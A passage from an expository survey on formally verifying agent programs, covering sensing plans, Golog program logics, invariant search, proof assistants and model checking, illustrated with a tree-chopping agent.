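              ∃s′ ( T*(start, s, end, s′) ∧ Goal(s′) ) )
```

Σ describes the plan, and T\*(start, s, end, s′) means that the plan, begun in situation s, can get from its first instruction to its stopping point, arriving in situation s′. The final situation s′ may be different for each s, so the plan can take two actions on a thin tree and two thousand on a thick one, as long as the tree ends up down each time.

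The formula describes where the plan leads, so it doesn't by itself prevent the plan from branching on something the agent can't find out. Levesque prevented that by restricting how one may write a plan. Belle restricts plans to diagrams in which every node except the last names an action, and the arrows leaving a node carry the possible readings from that action. In the diagram for the tree, an arrow goes from a node for *chop* to a node for *look*. From *look*, the arrow marked "standing" goes back to *chop* and the arrow marked "down" goes to the stopping point. Since arrows carry only readings, no diagram can contain the test *thickness* > 0, so the blindfolded agent's loop is not a plan.

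Levesque's own example concerned an agent that wants to board a flight and will not know the gate until it gets to the airport. Lespérance, in slides for *On the Semantics of Deliberation in IndiGolog*, writes out the plan:

```
go(Airport)
check_departures
if Parked(Flight123, GateA)
    then go(GateA) ; board_plane(Flight123)
    else go(GateB) ; board_plane(Flight123)
```

At first, the agent considers two kinds of situation possible, those with the plane at gate A and those with it at gate B. Going to the airport rules out neither. Checking the departures board rules out one, so the agent knows which branch to take when it reaches the "if". In both cases, that branch gets it onto the plane, so the agent can know before leaving home that the plan will work, even though it does not yet know which gate it will go to.

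Levesque also analysed variants of the plan with redundant or missing sensing actions. If the agent checks the board twice, the second check rules out no situations, because every situation that is still possible already agrees with the result. The plan is still correct but one action longer. If the agent never checks, then, as Lespérance points out, it does not know what to do at the test. If the test is removed too and the agent always goes to gate A, it can follow the plan, but the plan fails in every situation where the plane is at gate B. The same is true of the tree-chopping plan. Looking twice after every chop adds *n* actions for a tree of thickness *n*, and never looking leaves only fixed lists of chops, which the first section ruled out.

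### Always knowing the next step

Restricting the form of plans also excludes some programs that an agent could follow. An agent that knows the tree is exactly 5 units thick can execute "while *thickness* > 0 do *chop*" without sensing. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues therefore define directly which programs an agent can follow, in *On the Semantics of Deliberation in IndiGolog*. They call a program without choices epistemically feasible if, at every point it can reach, the agent either knows that the program is finished or knows which single step comes next.

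An epistemically feasible program need not terminate, so the correctness conditions of the previous section still matter. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that if a program is epistemically feasible, the agent executing it step by step finishes successfully in every environment the axioms allow if and only if the axioms entail that the program can terminate. Proving that the goal holds wherever the program ends then shows that the agent also achieves its goal.

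They needed the definition to repair IndiGolog, a version of Golog for agents that act and sense as they go along. IndiGolog has a search operator that looks ahead before committing to a step, and it originally allowed any step from which some successful completion existed. Consider

( a ; if φ then b else c ) | d

where all four actions are always possible and the agent will not know, after a, whether φ holds. Doing d finishes the program. Doing a also passes the original check, since either b or c would complete the program, but the agent is then stuck in front of a test it cannot evaluate. The repaired operator only commits to a step that belongs to an epistemically feasible program for finishing the task.

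The same paper proves that the agent knows a fact about the world exactly when the axioms and the readings so far entail it, provided that the axioms describe the initial state only by stating what the agent knows about it and that whatever the agent knows is true. A designer can then leave K out and work with a knowledge base made up of the axioms and the readings so far.

### Deliberating one reading at a time

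An agent with a knowledge base might choose its next step by checking what the knowledge base entails, and prepare for every reading that is consistent with (does not contradict) the knowledge base. In 2004, *On Ability to Autonomously Execute Agent Programs with Sensing*, by Sardiña, De Giacomo and colleagues, showed that this method gives the wrong answer for the tree. They saw the method as the natural one for agent languages and as typical of planners at the time.

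They state the method as a definition of when an agent knows how to execute a program. It is the smallest relation between programs and histories that satisfies two rules:

- The agent knows how to execute the program if the knowledge base entails that the program may stop.
- The agent knows how to execute the program if the knowledge base entails what the next action is and that it is possible, and if, for every consistent reading from that action, the agent knows how to execute what remains.

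Suppose the agent has chopped and looked *k* times and the tree has been standing every time. The knowledge base entails that the tree began with at least *k* + 1 units. After one more chop, "standing" is still a consistent reading, because the tree might have begun with *k* + 2. So the agent knows how to continue after *k* chops only if it knows how to continue after *k* + 1, which requires knowing how to continue after *k* + 2, and so on without end. The smallest relation contains only the cases that the rules force into it, and they never force in any of these, so by this definition the agent does not know how to fell the tree.

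The problem is an endless series of "standing" readings. Any finite part of the series is consistent with the axioms, but the whole series isn't, because under the axioms the tree has some finite thickness. Unlike the first-order axioms in the previous section, these axioms exclude a tree that never falls, but a method that checks each reading separately never applies them to the whole series.

The same failure occurs in many problems that don't involve trees. Sardiña and colleagues prove that for any program the definition accepts, a plan without loops could do the same job by branching only on what it has just sensed. Such a plan has a maximum number of steps that one can calculate in advance. If the agent knew that the tree was at most 10 units thick, the definition would accept the loop, because a tenth "standing" would contradict the knowledge base.

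Sardiña and colleagues correct the definition by fixing the environment before the agent starts, whereas the original method in effect switched to a thicker tree whenever the current one was about to fall. Let M be any interpretation in which the knowledge base is true. The agent still chooses each step by what the knowledge base entails, since it cannot see M, but every reading comes from M. The agent knows how to execute the program if, for every such M, it eventually reaches a point where it knows it may stop. In an interpretation where the thickness is *n*, *look* returns "standing" *n* − 1 times and then "down", and the agent stops after 2*n* actions. This is true for every *n*, so the agent knows how to fell the tree.

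The corrected definition accepts everything the original one accepts. So for programs without choices, an agent that deliberates using the original definition will not adopt a plan that fails, though it may give up on a task it could have done. Sardiña and colleagues think the original method may be a perfectly good way to build a planner, and object to it only as a definition of what an agent can do.

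Programs with choices need a further correction. Suppose treasure is behind one of two doors and the agent doesn't know which. Its program is to open either door, look, and then pass the test that it is at the treasure. In each interpretation, opening the door with the treasure behind it succeeds. If the agent may choose a different door in each interpretation, the corrected definition counts it as knowing how to reach the treasure, although it can only guess. Sardiña and colleagues therefore require one strategy, itself a program without choices, that the agent knows how to execute and that completes the original program in every interpretation. If the agent does not control the choices, as in languages where the interpreter picks any available step, they require the program to succeed however the choices are made.

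### Noisy sensors and actions

All of this assumes that a reading of "down" means that the tree is down. Levesque ended the 1996 paper with noisy sensors as an open problem, and Belle took it up in 2018, using an earlier theory of degrees of belief by Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque. In place of K, which either includes a situation or leaves it out, that theory gives each situation a weight p(s′, s). The agent's degree of belief in φ is the share of the total weight that belongs to situations where φ is true:

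```
Bel(φ, s)  =  (sum of p(s′, s) over all s′ where φ is true)
              / (sum of p(s′, s) over all s′)
```

When the agent acts or senses, the theory multiplies the weight of each possibility by the likelihood of what happened, as in Bayes' rule.

To see what this does to the tree program, suppose each thickness from 1 to 10 has probability 0.1, chopping always works, and *look* gives the wrong answer one time in ten, independently each time. After one chop the tree is down with probability 0.1. If *look* now returns "down", the agent's degree of belief that the tree is down should be

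(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

The original loop stops here, and half the time it leaves the tree standing. A second look that also returns "down" raises the degree of belief that the tree is down to 0.9, and a third raises it to nearly 0.99. No number of looks raises it to 1, so a program that relies on this sensor would never stop if it had to be certain first.

One response is to make the goal a degree of belief, such as believing to degree 0.9 that the tree is down. If the initial probabilities and the sensor's error rate are right, the tree will be down in at least 90 per cent of the runs that stop when the agent reaches that degree of belief. In the rest, the agent fails because it stops while the tree is still standing.

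Belle calls a plan epistemically correct if, from every situation the agent initially considers possible, following the plan and its readings leads the agent to stop with beliefs that satisfy the goal. In one example, both the chops and the sensor have normally distributed errors, and the goal is a degree of belief above 0.8 that at most 5 units remain. The agent chops and reads 5.5, which lowers its degree of belief below one half, so it chops again. Readings of 4.5 and 3.9 then raise it above 0.8, and the plan stops. Belle shows that the plan is correct for those readings, which is a much narrower claim than correctness for any readings the sensor might return.

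Belle also considers weaker standards for agents whose sensors are exact but whose actions may misfire. One requires only that the plan be able to succeed from each initial situation whose weight exceeds some threshold. Another requires that the total weight of the initial situations from which the plan can succeed reach a threshold. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.4 to a wooden tree of thickness 1, 0.4 to a wooden tree of thickness 2, and 0.2 to a metal tree that chopping does not affect. The loop can fell both wooden trees but would chop at the metal one for ever. It meets the first standard with a threshold of 0.3, since only the wooden trees have weights above that, and the second with a threshold of 0.7, since their weights add up to 0.8. Belle does not think any one definition of correctness is the preferred one.

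Epistemic correctness implies Levesque's kind of correctness when there is no noise, but with noise, an epistemically correct plan can have runs that never end. In Belle's example, a plan for cutting down a tree of thickness 1 begins with picking up a saw. The pickup may fail without the agent noticing. The agent then chops, and the plan stops if the tree is down but loops forever if it is still standing. Epistemic correctness depends only on the readings that the agent gets when its intended action takes place. If the agent does pick up the saw, the tree comes down and the plan stops, so the plan is epistemically correct even though a failed pickup makes it loop forever.

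## Constructing proofs with program logics and proof assistants

The induction on thickness proved one program correct, and a different program would need a new argument. The definition of *Do* gives little help in finding one. Liu (2002) points out in *A Hoare-Style Proof System for Robot Programs* that even a simple Golog program can expand into a very complicated formula, and that a formal semantics makes proofs possible without providing a systematic way to construct them. Program logics provide a systematic way by giving a rule for each construct in the language, so a proof can follow the structure of the program.

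### Triples, invariants and measures

Hoare published the best-known program logic in 1969, for ordinary languages in which the basic instruction assigns a value to a variable. Its formulas, now called Hoare triples, have the form {P} δ {Q}. This means that if P holds before program δ runs, and δ terminates, then Q holds afterwards. In Golog, {P} δ {Q} abbreviates

∀s, s′ ( P[s] ∧ *Do*(δ, s, s′) → Q[s′] )

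where s ranges over the situations that the agent can reach by possible actions. A triple is therefore a claim of partial correctness. These are four of the rules:

```
Sequence      from {P} δ1 {R} and {R} δ2 {Q}
              infer {P} δ1 ; δ2 {Q}

Choice        from {P} δ1 {Q} and {P} δ2 {Q}
              infer {P} δ1 | δ2 {Q}

Consequence   from P → P1, {P1} δ {Q1} and Q1 → Q
              infer {P} δ {Q}

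While         from {I ∧ φ} δ {I}
              infer {I} while φ do δ {I ∧ ¬φ}
```

The formula I in the last rule is a loop invariant, a condition that each pass through the loop preserves. If I holds at the start, it still holds when the loop stops, and the test φ is then false. Whoever writes the proof has to find I, which is usually the hard part.

For the tree-chopping loop W, the invariant is *thickness* ≥ 0:

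```
{thickness ≥ 0 ∧ thickness > 0}  chop  {thickness ≥ 0}
{thickness ≥ 0}                  look  {thickness ≥ 0}
{thickness ≥ 0}                  W     {thickness ≥ 0 ∧ ¬(thickness > 0)}
```

The final condition is equivalent to *thickness* = 0, because the failed test shows that the thickness is not positive and the invariant rules out negative values.

None of this shows that W stops, because a triple covers only runs that finish. To prove termination, we need a measure, a whole number that falls with every pass through the loop. A whole number cannot fall forever, so the number of passes is finite. For W, the measure is the thickness. Cousot (1990) calls the general version of this argument Floyd's well-founded set method, after sets that have no infinite descending sequence. We also have to check that no pass can block. The earlier induction proved all of this together, whereas a program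 logic lets us prove each part separately.

### Hoare's method for Golog

Golog's basic instructions are actions that the modeller defines, so Hoare's rule for assignments does not apply. Liu replaces it with triples taken from the successor state axioms. If an axiom makes fluent F true after action A exactly when Φ was true before, then {Φ} A {F} is an axiom of the proof system, which amounts to one step of regression. Liu also lets a proof use any fact that the domain theory entails about all reachable situations, which separates reasoning about the program from reasoning about the domain. For simplicity, the system covers only true-or-false fluents, so it would need a small extension to handle thickness.

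One of Liu's examples is a program that keeps moving some block onto another as long as at least two blocks are on the table. A nine-line proof shows that if at least one block is on the table at the start, exactly one is on the table when the program stops. The invariant is that at least one block is on the table. It holds because the program moves a block only when at least two are on the table, and each move can lift only one of them. The proof covers only runs that finish, and some never do. For example, if A and B are on the table and C is on A, the program may keep moving C back and forth between B and A forever.

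Another example is a recursive procedure that takes a tower apart and puts all its blocks on the table. Liu proves that every block that is in the tower or already on the table ends up on the table. The more obvious claim, that every block in the tower ends up on the table, is too weak for Liu's recursion rule, which lets one assume the claim for the inner call while proving it for the whole procedure. Once the top block is on the table, it no longer belongs to the remaining tower, so the assumption about the inner call doesn't guarantee that it stays there.

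Liu proves that the system is sound. For programs without procedures it is also relatively complete, meaning that every true triple has a proof, provided that the needed facts about the domain are available and the language can express the weakest condition under which a program guarantees its result. The language of the blocks world cannot always express that condition. For example, Liu describes a program that builds a tower of even height and leaves out at most one block. It ends with a single tower if the number of blocks is even, but no formula in the language can express this.

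### Finding invariants automatically

Li and Liu (2015), in *Automatic Verification of Partial Correctness of Golog Programs*, automated the search for invariants. Their method, extended regression, carries the goal backward through a whole program, much as ordinary regression carries a question backward through a list of actions. At a loop "while φ do δ", it looks for a formula η that meets two conditions:

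- If η and φ hold, then η still holds after δ.
- If η holds and φ does not, the goal holds.

The search starts with the formula "the goal holds or φ holds", which always meets the condition about the goal. If a pass through the loop can make that formula false, the system adds further requirements until it finds an invariant or stops without one. For the tree, the starting formula is *thickness* = 0 ∨ *thickness* > 0, which is already the right invariant. But confirming this takes arithmetic, which Li and Liu's system could not handle.

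The system verified 22 programs in nine domains. In half of the programs, the starting formula was already an invariant for every loop. One of the harder programs controls a two-handed robot that carries objects from place B to place A. Its outer loop makes the trips, and inner loops load and unload the objects. The system found that between trips every object is at A or B, and that during loading and unloading every object is at A, at B or in the robot's grip. The whole verification took 32 seconds.

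The system also tests the program on a few small example states and discards any candidate invariant that is false in a state where the program reaches the loop. If a test run finishes without achieving the goal, the system reports that the program is incorrect. It reports that a program is correct only after a theorem prover has confirmed the invariants.

The system can also return a third answer, "undetermined", because the method is incomplete. Adding the weakest sufficient requirement each time may never produce an invariant, so the system takes shortcuts using three kinds of formula. The right invariant may not be among them. The theorem prover may also run out of time.

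Mo, Li and Liu, in *Automatic Verification of Golog Programs via Predicate Abstraction*, extended the approach to arithmetic by building candidate invariants from a finite set of predicates, most of them taken from the program and its goal. In one test program, which is similar to the tree example, a pointer starts at the right-hand end of a row of cells and moves left one cell at a time until it reaches 0, marking cells as it goes. The system took one second to find the invariant that every cell to the right of the pointer is marked. It succeeded in five of six arithmetic domains. In the sixth, it needed to add two facts at once because neither was enough alone, and searching through pairs would have taken too long. The added generality also made the system slower, and in one of the older domains the longest verification took 1,388 seconds instead of 46.

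Mo and colleagues also check strategies for games, including one where two players take turns removing one, two or three stones and whoever takes the last stone loses. The winning strategy always leaves the opponent with one more than a multiple of four. They consider a faulty version that takes two stones instead of three when the number left is a multiple of four. A player who uses it wins every game that finishes, so the strategy is partially correct. But from four stones, the player can end up facing a single stone, for which the strategy has no move, and the program blocks. They therefore verify separately that the strategy always has a move.

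### The situation calculus in a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof as a person constructs it, and fills in routine steps itself. In *The Cognitive Agents Specification Language and Verification Environment for Multiagent Systems*, Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque (2002) used a proof assistant called PVS to build CASLve, an environment for proofs about multiagent systems. They write the agents' programs in ConGolog, and the domain theory describes what each agent knows and wants.

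PVS uses higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as objects, so the second-order definitions of the situation calculus pose no special difficulty. Shapiro and colleagues declare situations as a data type with two constructors, one for initial situations and one for *do*(a, s). PVS then generates most of the foundational axioms, including induction over situations. The researchers also declare programs as a data type, with a constructor for each ConGolog instruction.

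One of their theorems, a general version of the argument from measures, is that a program terminates if, for every possible sequence of steps, there is a whole number that falls with each step and reaches 0 only when no further step is possible. For W, the number of steps remaining meets this condition. At the top of the loop with thickness *n*, it is 3*n* + 1, since each pass consists of a test, a chop and a look, and the program ends with one more test. Thickness alone doesn't meet the condition, because looking is a step that doesn't change the thickness.

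They then proved that every program without while-loops or open-ended repetition terminates. The proof shows that each step reduces the program's length, which is the largest number of actions and tests it could still perform. PVS splits this proof into one case for each kind of instruction. A test, for example, has length 1 and leaves an empty program of length 0, so that case only requires showing that 0 < 1.

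CASLve encodes a program containing a variable as a function that returns a program for each value of the variable. This caused a problem, because such a function could return *chop* for 1, *chop ; chop* for 2, and so on. The program "pick a number and run the corresponding program" would then count as having no loops, although nothing limits its length in advance. Shapiro and colleagues excluded this by requiring all the programs such a function returns to have the same structure.

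Shapiro and colleagues' main example is a meeting scheduler in which organiser agents send requests to personal agents that manage people's diaries. The organisers' programs have no unbounded loops, so the theorem shows that they terminate. The personal agents can respond to requests indefinitely, but they act only when an organiser sends a request, and each response is finite. The whole system should therefore terminate if the process that makes time pass has a limit. In 2002 this was still an informal argument. They planned to complete the proof in CASLve, and suggested that existing techniques for combining proofs about separate agents might help to prove partial correctness.

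### Proofs about beliefs and goals

A Golog program does not have to include its goal. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* (de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, 2002) introduced GOAL, a language in which the agent stores its goals as formulas alongside its beliefs. B φ means that the agent believes φ, and G φ means that it has the goal φ. An agent cannot have a goal that it believes it has already achieved, and by default it keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved it.

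A GOAL program is a set of conditional actions, each consisting of an action and a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals. The program doesn't fix their order. A scheduler repeatedly picks one, and if the agent cannot perform it at that moment, nothing happens. De Boer and colleagues assume that the scheduler is fair, meaning that it keeps returning to every action forever. This assumption is about how the agent runs and is separate from any assumption about the environment.

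Their proof method has two levels. At the lower level, triples describe single actions. The user supplies triples for how each action changes the agent's beliefs, and general rules then determine the effect on its goals. One such rule is {G φ} a {B φ ∨ G φ}, which means that after any action other than explicitly dropping goals, the agent either still has the goal or believes that it has achieved it. At the upper level, a temporal logic, which describes how things change over a run, has operators for whole runs:

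- "φ unless ψ" means that once φ holds, it continues to hold until ψ does, or forever if ψ never does.
- "φ ensures ψ" means that φ unless ψ, and also that ψ eventually holds whenever φ does.
- "φ leads to ψ" means that whenever φ holds, ψ holds then or later, though φ may stop holding in the meantime.

Triples for single actions are enough to prove an "ensures" claim:

```
from  {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {φ ∨ ψ}   for every conditional action b
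and   {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {ψ}       for at least one conditional action b
infer φ ensures ψ
```

To see why, suppose φ holds and ψ never becomes true. By the condition on every action, φ still holds whichever action the scheduler picks. Since the scheduler is fair, it eventually picks the action that makes ψ true, which contradicts the supposition. "Leads to" claims then follow by chaining "ensures" claims and by combining cases that lead to the same result.

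Suppose an agent has the goal of felling a tree that it believes has thickness 2. Its only conditional action is to chop while it has that goal. The triples for chopping show that believing the thickness is 2 ensures believing it is 1, which ensures believing that the tree is down. Together, these steps show that the agent eventually believes it has achieved its goal.

De Boer and colleagues apply the method to an agent that buys two books online. The proof has seven "ensures" steps:

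1. From the user's home page, the agent gets to the shop's main page.
2. From there, it gets to the page for one of the two books.
3. It puts that book in the cart.
4. It returns to the main page, with the book either still in the cart or already bought.
5. It gets to the page for the other book.
6. It puts that book in the cart.
7. It has bought both books.

The program does not determine which book comes first, so the proof splits into two cases after step 2. Step 4 allows the agent either to pay for the first book straight away or to go back for the other one. The proof must also show at each step that no other action interferes. On the home page, for example, searching for a book has no effect because its condition requires the agent to be on the shop's main page.

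The proof establishes that the agent comes to believe it has bought both books. Concluding that it really has bought them requires the separate assumption that its beliefs are accurate. The framework also cannot model *look* on a tree of unknown thickness, because it requires the agent's current beliefs and action to determine its next beliefs, and the same look from the same beliefs may show either a standing tree or a fallen one.

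### A machine-checked version of GOAL

De Boer and colleagues wrote out the first step of the bookshop proof and left the rest to the reader, but a proof assistant requires every step. In *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents*, Jensen formalised the GOAL framework in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and proved that the framework's rules are sound. The formalisation is about 2,400 lines long.

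About 1,100 more lines verify an example agent that starts at a drop zone, goes to a room, moves next to a block, picks it up, brings it back and puts it down. The proof has five steps, one for each action, and only one action is useful in any state. Part of the work was proving that the triples describing the actions are consistent. If they contradicted one another, no agent could satisfy them all, and anything would follow from them, including that the agent reaches its goal. Jensen therefore requires a proof that some way of updating the agent's beliefs satisfies every triple.

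That is a lot of proof for a very simple agent, and Jensen reports that constructing such proofs by hand can be quite tedious. The framework covers only one agent at a time. Its logic is propositional, so it has no variables that range over objects or numbers. A tree would need a separate proposition for each thickness, and no single proof could cover them all. *On using Theorem Proving for Cognitive Agent-oriented Programming* (Jensen, Hindriks and Villadsen) describes the extensive work on logics for verifying such agents as mostly theoretical.

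### Translating the whole program into logic

*A Logic of Agent Programs* (Alechina, Dastani and colleagues, 2007) translates programs in SimpleAPL, a small language for agents with beliefs, goals and plans, into expressions of propositional dynamic logic, whose formulas can contain programs. The formula [δ]p means that p holds after every way δ can finish, and ⟨δ⟩p means that δ can finish with p true. A triple {P} δ {Q} corresponds to P → [δ]Q. For the earlier program *chop*\* and a standing tree, ⟨*chop*\*⟩*down* is true and [*chop*\*]*down* is false.

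Since formulas can contain both operators, the logic can express both that a program can reach its goal and that it never finishes anywhere else. Standard propositional dynamic logic also has a procedure that decides whether any formula is valid, so a computer can do the proving. *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs* presents the SimpleAPL version as a sound and complete logic for automatic verification. As with GOAL, the limitation is that a propositional language cannot cover trees of every thickness at once.

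The same SimpleAPL program can behave differently depending on how the interpreter runs it, for instance on whether the agent finishes one plan before starting another. Alechina and colleagues therefore include the execution strategy in the translation, and prove for two strategies that the logic's models match the language's behaviour. A SimpleAPL proof can rely on the order that a particular strategy guarantees, whereas a GOAL proof covers every fair scheduler. To handle agents that revise their plans while running, *Reasoning about Plan Revision in Agent Programs* (Alechina, 2012) adds an operator for the agent's current plan.

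### What a checked proof leaves to trust

Anyone who relies on a machine-checked proof has to trust the checker. Isabelle checks every proof with a small central program called the kernel, so an error elsewhere in the system cannot make it accept a false theorem. PVS has no comparably small kernel, and users also have to trust its built-in decision procedures. Li and Liu's verifier depends on both an external theorem prover and the code that generates the questions for it.

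The definitions need checking too, because a valid proof about a wrongly defined language may not apply to the real one. Shapiro and colleagues reduced this risk by proving in PVS that their encodings of situations and of repeated program steps agree with the published definitions. Those theorems do not show that either set of definitions matches what an interpreter does when it runs a program.

Jensen took the block-collecting agent from an actual GOAL program but simplified it considerably for the proof. Jensen had outlined a mechanical translation from GOAL code into the logic in earlier work, but did not formalise it in Isabelle. The theorem is therefore about the agent's specification in the logic. Applying it to a running agent also means trusting the translation, the interpreter or compiler, and the fairness of the scheduler.

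A single action in a robot's program may involve a lot of other software. Hofmann (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, gives the example of a robot that needs its camera to grasp an object. The Golog program treats grasping as one step with a certain effect, but the camera takes time to start and may interfere with the sensors of nearby machines if it stays on. A proof about the Golog program alone cannot show that the camera is off while the robot is moving, or that the arm never holds a heavy object for more than ten seconds. Hofmann argues that such guarantees are possible only if the model includes the low-level system.

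## Checking every run automatically

The proofs so far all needed a person or a search procedure to supply an idea, such as an invariant or a measure. If an agent and its environment can be in only finitely many states, a computer can check the agent without such an idea. It can visit every state that any run reaches and look for a run that fails. This method, called model checking, covers every run of the model, including infinite runs, which no test could finish.

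### Building and searching the graph

The original tree example has no fault to find, so suppose the axe can go blunt. It starts with sharpness 2. Chopping with a sharp axe reduces the tree's thickness and the axe's sharpness by one each, and chopping with a blunt axe (sharpness 0) changes nothing. The tree starts with thickness 1, 2 or 3, and the agent runs the original loop, chopping and looking until the tree is down.

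A state has to record everything that affects what happens next, which here means the thickness, the sharpness and the next instruction. The checker starts with a list of the three initial states. It takes a state from the list, works out where the next instruction leads, and draws an arrow to that state. If the state is new, it goes on the list. When the list is empty, the graph is complete:

```
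(1, 2, chop) → (0, 1, look) → (0, 1, stop)

(2, 2, chop) → (1, 1, look) → (1, 1, chop) → (0, 0, look) → (0, 0, stop)

(3, 2, chop) → (2, 1, look) → (2, 1, chop) → (1, 0, look) → (1, 0, chop)

↑______________|
```

There are 13 states. Chopping in the last state of the third row leads back to a state the checker has already visited, so it adds an arrow but no new state. If an action had several possible results, the checker would draw an arrow for each and follow them all.

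To find out whether every run fells the tree, the checker sets aside the four states in which the thickness is 0. A run that never reaches the goal has to stay within the other nine states, where it either gets stuck or goes on forever. If it goes on forever, it must revisit a state. So the checker only has to look for a dead end or a cycle that a run can reach without passing through the goal. It finds the cycle in the third row and returns the run leading to it as a counterexample. In that run, the tree starts with thickness 3. The agent chops twice, which leaves a thickness of 1 and a blunt axe, and then keeps chopping and looking forever.

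This counterexample suggests a repair. If the agent sharpens the axe back to 2 before each chop, the graph has 12 states and no cycles. The only state without a next step is one where the tree is down, so every run ends there.

Practical checkers use the same kind of search for many other properties, which users write in a temporal logic. The checker turns the negation of the property into a small automaton that accepts violating runs, then searches for a run of the program that the automaton accepts.

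### What a bound leaves out

If the model had included only thicknesses 1 and 2, the checker would have built just the first two rows of the graph. It would have found nothing wrong with the agent that never sharpens its axe, because the fault first appears at thickness 3. A model checker's result is a proof, but only for the initial states in the model.

The repaired program has four states for each unit of thickness that the model allows, so there are 4,000 for trees up to 1,000 units thick and 4 million for trees up to a million. With no limit on the thickness, the graph is infinite and the checker never finishes building it. The induction for the loop W avoided this problem because it didn't require listing every case.

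Treating every positive thickness as a single state, "standing", makes the graph finite but loses the measure that fell with every chop. A chop from "standing" can then lead either back to "standing" or to "down", because the model no longer records the thickness that decides between them. The checker would find a cycle in which the tree stands forever, although no actual tree has such a run. The merged model still contains every real run, so if none of its runs enters a bad state, no run of the real system does either. Merging is therefore more useful for maintenance goals than for achievement goals.

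### Running BDI programs inside a model checker

So far, the model has been written by hand. To check an actual agent program, someone has to turn it into a model, and a mistake in the translation can make the result worthless. Earlier researchers had translated programs written in AgentSpeak, a BDI language, into the input language of a model checker called Spin. Their method was specific to AgentSpeak, so every other language would have needed its own. In *Model checking agent programming languages* (2011), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues avoided the translation by running the agent program itself inside a model checker.

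Dennis and colleagues' tool, Agent Java PathFinder, extends Java PathFinder, which checks Java programs by running them on its own virtual machine. Wherever execution could continue in more than one way, Java PathFinder saves the state, follows one way, and later returns to try the others. It abandons a path when it reaches a state it has already visited. They also supply Java components for building interpreters for BDI languages. Because such an interpreter is a Java program, exploring all its executions also explores all executions of the agent program it is running.

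The checker can fail to recognise repeated states. If the interpreter counts its steps, for example, no two states on a run are identical, and the checker keeps exploring states that differ only in the count. Dennis and colleagues mark such data so that the checker ignores it when comparing states. They had not proved that their interpreters behave exactly as the original languages' definitions require, so anyone relying on a result still has to trust the interpreter.

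Users can state properties about what an agent believes, has as a goal, intends or has just done, and about what is true in the environment. In one example, a manager looks for an agent to carry out a task, and three agents can volunteer. Checking that the manager eventually believes the task is done took 152 states, and checking that the task is eventually done in the environment took 106. Other properties of the same system took between 79 and 294 states.

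The environment also has to be a Java program, so for a robot, someone must write a simplified version of the physical world. This program can choose each sensor reading nondeterministically, so that the checker explores a branch for every possible reading. In the tree example, *look* could then return "standing" or "down" at any time, whatever the agent had done. The checker could not show that the agent ever finishes, because it would find a run in which the reading is always "standing". It could show that the agent never chops after a reading of "down", and this would be true however the real tree and sensor behaved. Choosing readings this way is therefore better suited to verifying what an agent does given its beliefs than to verifying outcomes.

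Choosing inputs this way also lets researchers leave out the software that controls a robot's continuous movement. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) analyse the decision-making component of autonomous systems in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. Hybrid automata, the traditional alternative, combine discrete decisions and continuous change in one model and scale poorly as the decisions become more complex.

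Agent Java PathFinder is slow. The 2011 paper compares it with two earlier systems on an example with two robots that find and burn two pieces of rubbish on a 5 by 5 grid. All three checked the same property:

| System | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak translated for Spin | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| AgentSpeak translated for Java PathFinder | 236,946 | 18 hours |
| Agent Java PathFinder | 23,655 | 9 hours |

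Agent Java PathFinder explored about a fourteenth as many states as Spin but took around 500 times as long. It explored less than one state per second because each step of the agent requires executing many Java instructions. The number of states also grew exponentially as the researchers added agents, and their examples had only a handful of agents. This growth, called the state-space explosion, eventually becomes unmanageable even with a faster checker.

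### Three robots in a warehouse

*Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) returns to translation. The vGOAL language is based on GOAL, and its interpreter makes an agent's decisions directly from a formal specification. A translator generates a state graph from the specification and passes it to one of two fast existing checkers, NuSMV for ordinary properties or Storm for probabilistic ones. Yang and Holvoet prove that the graph has the same behaviour as the specification. This addresses the worry about faulty translations, although the proof covers only the translation algorithm, not the code that implements it.

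They tried the method on a real system of three mobile robots that carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off point. The robots compete for permission to enter locations, and their actions can fail. In the smallest case, with one delivery per robot, the graph had 1,799 states, and the whole process took about a minute and a half on a laptop. With three deliveries per robot, the graph had 45,743 states, and the process took more than seven hours. Checking the properties with NuSMV took 24 minutes of that, and generating the graph took the rest.

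One of the two properties they timed was that the robots always stay within safe battery levels and locations, which is a claim about every run. The other was that the robots complete their deliveries in at least one run without errors. This is an existence claim, which is much weaker than claiming that the robots always finish. The stronger claim would be false in this model, because a robot's movement can fail in a way that crashes the system.

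To find faults sooner, Yang and Holvoet split the seven-hour problem into 11 smaller ones. Three check the robots individually, and eight check all three robots together with one delivery each, covering every combination of the two pick-up stations. All 11 checks took 25 minutes in total. Any error they find is a real error in the full system, but Yang and Holvoet do not prove that the checks find every error. A fault that arises only when one robot starts its second delivery while another is still on its first could escape all 11.

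### No checker for every program

The search will always end if the graph is finite, but no method can guarantee this for arbitrary agent programs.

Suppose a checker could determine, for any agent program, whether it always fells the tree. Take any program P and build an agent that first runs P without touching the tree, and then runs the tree-chopping loop. This agent fells the tree exactly when P halts, so the checker could also determine whether P halts, whatever program P is. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on what a program computes and some programs have it while others don't.

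A real computer has finite memory, so its graph is finite, but this helps little in practice because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

Because of Rice's theorem, an automatic checker must either leave some programs undecided, as Li and Liu's does, or accept only a restricted class of programs and environments. A particular program can still be proved correct, as W was by induction.

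### The cost of verifying and of designing an agent

When a procedure exists, we also need to know how long it takes. Computer scientists classify problems by how the time and memory needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. It is in PSPACE if some algorithm solves it using memory that stays within such a limit, however long it takes. NP, which lies between them, contains problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

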